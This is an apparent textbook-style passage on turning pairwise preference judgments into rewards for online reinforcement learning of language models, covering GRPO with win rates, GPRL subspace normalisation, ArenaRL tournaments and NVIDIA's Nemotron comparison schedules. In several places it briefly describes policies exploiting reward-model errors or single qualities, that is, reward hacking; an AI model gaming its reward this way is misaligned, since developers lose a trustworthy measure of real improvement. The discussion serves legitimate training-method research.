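The SPPO and DPO loops label thousands of responses before training on them. Online reinforcement learning takes much smaller steps, sampling responses to a batch of prompts, rewarding them and updating the policy before it samples again. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, needs one reward per response, so a developer who uses a joint model has to convert its comparisons into rewards.

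### Win rates as rewards

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to move any probability too far in one step, and the usual KL penalty applies.

With a joint model, the reward can be a response's average probability of beating the others in its group, or simply its share of wins. In the earlier four-response matrix, A narrowly beats everything and B beats C and D easily. The two kinds of reward give these advantages:

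| Response | Average probability of winning | Advantage | Share of wins | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.74 | 1.48 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.64 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.32 | −1.15 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Training on probabilities mainly reinforces B, while training on verdicts mainly reinforces A. As in SPPO, the average probability estimates a response's win rate against the current policy. GRPO with win rates is therefore a form of self-play, and it can cycle without converging in the same way when preferences are cyclic.

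The average reward is 0.5 in both cases, as it would be for any other group, because the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1. A chart of average reward therefore stays flat whether the policy is improving or getting worse. With a scalar reward model, the average can rise, although this may only mean that the policy is exploiting the model's errors. To measure progress with win rates, a developer needs an outside reference, such as an earlier checkpoint or another model's answers. *Writing-Zero*, for example, tracks progress with a separate reward model.

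### Whether win rates reduce noise

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train image generators in *Pref-GRPO* and argue that win rates make training more stable. Scalar reward models often give similar images almost the same score, and dividing by the small standard deviation of those scores turns trivial gaps into large advantages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, describe the same problem in training agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps.

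GRPO amplifies differences in win rates in the same way, because it divides them by their standard deviation too. If four responses are practically equal but the judge still ranks them, the first gets an advantage of 1.34 and the last −1.34, the same as if they differed greatly in quality. Win rates do limit the effect of an extreme score, but otherwise they help only if the judge orders similar responses more reliably when it compares them directly.

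An ablation by Wang and colleagues suggests that the choice of reward model matters more than converting scores to win rates. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on either scores from a scalar model, win rates computed from those scores, or win rates from a model that compares two images. Its result on their benchmark of how well images match prompts rose from 61.30 before training to 63.62, 64.32 and 69.46, respectively. Converting scores to win rates accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points between the first and third methods, and changing the reward model accounts for the rest. The conversion also noticeably reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark images, so it may matter more for stability than for the final score.

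*Think-RM* (2025) reports a similar comparison for text. Policies trained with pairwise reasoning judges reached length-controlled win rates of about 32%, compared with 27.5% for a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry model. The pairwise judges also wrote out their reasoning, which may explain part of the gain.

### Separate advantages for each GPM subspace

GPM's preference score is a weighted sum over several subspaces, the planes in which each response has a point. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use these subspaces separately. For each prompt, their method, GPRL, works as follows:

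1. Sample eight responses from the policy and run a frozen GPM on each, which gives each response one point in each of three subspaces.
2. In each subspace, average each response's scores against the other seven.
3. Divide these averages by their standard deviation in that subspace. Their mean is already zero, by skew-symmetry.
4. Add up the three results, with a weight for each subspace, and use the total as the advantage in GRPO's usual update.

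Suppose four responses average 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6 in one subspace and −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 in another. Summing the raw scores favours the first response. If each subspace is normalised separately and given equal weight, the two cancel exactly, so every advantage is zero. Separate normalisation prevents a subspace with large scores from dominating, but it also gives tiny differences, which may be noise, as much influence as large ones.

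GPRL also monitors how the variance of these averages is divided among the subspaces. If α_l is subspace l's share of the total variance, the drift at step t is

D(t) = Σ_l α_l(t) log[ α_l(t) / α_l(0) ]

If three subspaces start with equal shares and the shares become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the drift is 0.15. If they become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.46. When drift exceeds a threshold of 0.20, a controller reduces the weights of subspaces whose shares have grown and increases the others. In the second case, one adjustment changes the weights from 1 each to 0.45, 1.27 and 1.27. Each adjustment also increases the KL penalty by half, up to 20 times its initial strength. Both changes fade once drift falls below the threshold.

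GPRL is meant to stop the policy from exploiting one quality at the expense of the rest. Umer and colleagues prove that it prefers a balanced response to one that gains in a single subspace but loses more, after weighting, in the others. Any weighted sum has this property, including a scalar reward that adds up several qualities. When they contrast GPRL with scalar rewards, they assume a scalar reward that already ranks the exploiting response higher. The case for GPRL therefore depends on its experimental results.

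### Where GPRL's gains come from

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs, or passes over the prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPRL with an 8-billion-parameter GPM reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Without length control, the win rates were 48.33% and 40.51%, which narrows the lead from 14.6 points to 7.8. GPRL also scored higher on MT-Bench, 8.33 to 7.69.

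The ablations remove one part at a time. These are the length-controlled win rates, with answer lengths for the larger preference models:

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | Answer length, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Bradley-Terry | 39.87 | 41.92 | 1,893 |
| GPRL with one subspace | 39.92 | 44.21 | 1,738 |
| Three subspaces, shared normalisation | 47.13 | 52.34 | 2,104 |
| Three subspaces, no controller | 47.13 | 52.84 | 1,742 |
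| Full GPRL | 51.08 | 56.51 | 1,600 |

With one subspace, separate normalisation changes nothing, and the controller has no effect because that subspace's share of the variance is always 100%. This version is close to the Bradley-Terry baseline. The larger model's score rose to 51.86% with two subspaces and 56.51% with three, but was 55.74% with six.

The table doesn't include a version with three subspaces but without separate normalisation or the controller. That version would be roughly ordinary GRPO rewarded with GPM's overall score. For the larger model, normalisation adds 4.2 points and the controller adds 3.7. If those effects are additive, the missing version would score about 48.7%, and GPM itself would account for a little under half of the 14.6-point lead. For the smaller model, GPM would account for about 3.3 of the 11.2 points.

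The controller's contribution is doubtful at this stage of training. Without it, drift at the end of the third epoch was 0.11 for the larger GPM and 0.18 for the smaller one. Both are below the threshold, so the controller should have had nothing to correct unless drift had been higher earlier. After two epochs, when drift was about 0.04, the larger model's run without the controller was ahead, at 55.92% against 53.96%. If the controller hadn't acted by then, this 2-point gap was due to chance.

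Longer training provides better evidence that the controller helps. After five epochs, the larger model scored 56.47% with it and 47.82% without it, and drift without it had reached 0.27. However, the stronger KL penalty may explain much of the improvement, and an ablation that changed only the penalty would help test this. Stopping the run without the controller after two epochs would also have come within 0.6 points of the full method's three-epoch result.

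### Whether the subspaces have meanings

Umer and colleagues describe the three subspaces as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness, but report no test of these labels. In their main runs, they gave every subspace a weight of 1 instead of using GPM's prompt-dependent weights.

Equal weights make the subspace labels harder to justify. Replacing every response's points in two subspaces with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, leaves all preference scores and vector lengths unchanged. If the GPM also had equal weights during training, both versions would fit the preference data equally well, so a subspace for accuracy and another for safety would fit no better than two mixtures of accuracy and safety. GPRL's advantages and its drift measure would differ between the two versions, because they treat each subspace separately.

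A developer could test the labels with pairs of responses that differ in only one quality, such as a single factual error. If the labels are right, most of the score difference should appear in one subspace, the same one across many prompts.

### Tournaments for agents

Pairwise judges that reason or read long texts use a lot of compute, so the schedule of which pairs to compare matters more in online training than it does with GPM. Zhang and colleagues tested five schedules while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to plan trips with map and ticket tools. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max compared pairs drawn from eight attempts at each request, judging each pair in both orders on the reasoning and tool use as well as the answer. Zhang and colleagues then converted the attempts' ranks into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst.

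The table shows how often the trained model beat reference answers from stronger models on 250 test requests, ignoring ties:

| Schedule | Comparisons for 8 attempts | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 |
| Every attempt against one anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 |

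The seeded knockout first compares each attempt with an anchor, which the policy generates by always choosing the most probable token. It then uses the results to keep strong attempts from meeting in the early rounds. It did about as well as comparing all pairs, with half the compute. With 250 requests, though, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of the top three schedules is uncertain.

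With 16 attempts per request, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%, while GRPO with scalar scores from the same judge stayed at 16.4%. This gap is too large to be sampling error, but the GRPO judge scored only the final answer, while the evaluation also considered the reasoning. The judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two evaluators. Human judgments agreed with the automatic ones 73.9% of the time, so the gain is less likely to reflect only that judge's preferences.

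ArenaRL gives one reward to a whole attempt, so it penalizes even the good steps in a poor attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) instead study preferences between individual steps, each a situation and the action taken in it. They prove that, under standard conditions on the environment, an optimal policy needs only the current situation to choose an action. Like other Nash policies, it may have to choose its actions at random. Their algorithm approaches such a policy at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of iterations.

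### Cheaper schedules for chat and writing

The simplest way to reward a group is to compare every pair of responses in it, as Wang and colleagues did for images. With 16 images per prompt, this took 480 judge requests and 22 seconds per training step, compared with 64 requests and 5 seconds for scalar scores. Running the requests in parallel reduced the delay. The requests covered each pair in only one order, so position bias could still affect the rewards.

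*Writing-Zero* needs far fewer comparisons. It picks one response from the group at random and compares the others with it. A response that wins gets an advantage of +1, and one that loses gets −1. In the four-response example, choosing B as the reference rewards only A, while choosing D rewards A, B and C. Averaged over all possible references, a response's advantage is twice its win rate, minus 1, so the method gives a noisy estimate of the win-rate reward.

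NVIDIA has used three comparison schedules for its open Nemotron models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason about two responses, rate each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and rank the pair from 1 to 6. NVIDIA arranged the 16 responses to each prompt in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. With 128 prompts per step, that is 2,048 judge calls instead of 15,360.

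Each response comes first in one comparison and second in the other, and its reward is the average of its two ratings. A fixed bonus for coming first therefore raises every reward equally, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean. If the responses it is compared with are weak, the ratings limit how much this distorts its reward, because they measure helpfulness and not just which response won.

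The rule for ties is less carefully designed. When two responses have equal ratings, it subtracts the ranking from 3.5, adds the result to the first rating, and subtracts it from the second. Two responses rated 4 with the strongest possible ranking end up at 6.5 and 1.5, a gap of 5, which is larger than the ratings alone could produce.

The policy's reasoning also grew longer during training, although the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses that were shorter than others in the same group, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports 30% less verbosity with no loss of accuracy. *SERL* (2025), in which the policy judges its own responses, controls length by counting only comparisons between responses of similar length.

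For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA compared all pairs of responses to improve the signal. Then, for the chat training in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it compared every response with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B. This takes only one comparison per response, and the average result can rise as the policy improves.

Once the policy nearly always beats a fixed reference response, comparisons with that reference distinguish poorly between good responses. GRPO's normalisation then gives small judging errors as much influence as real differences. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) also compares each response with a fixed answer, but it uses PPO, an older algorithm whose advantages scale with the reward. In this setup, the training signal shrinks as the win probability approaches 1, which the paper presents as protection against reward hacking.
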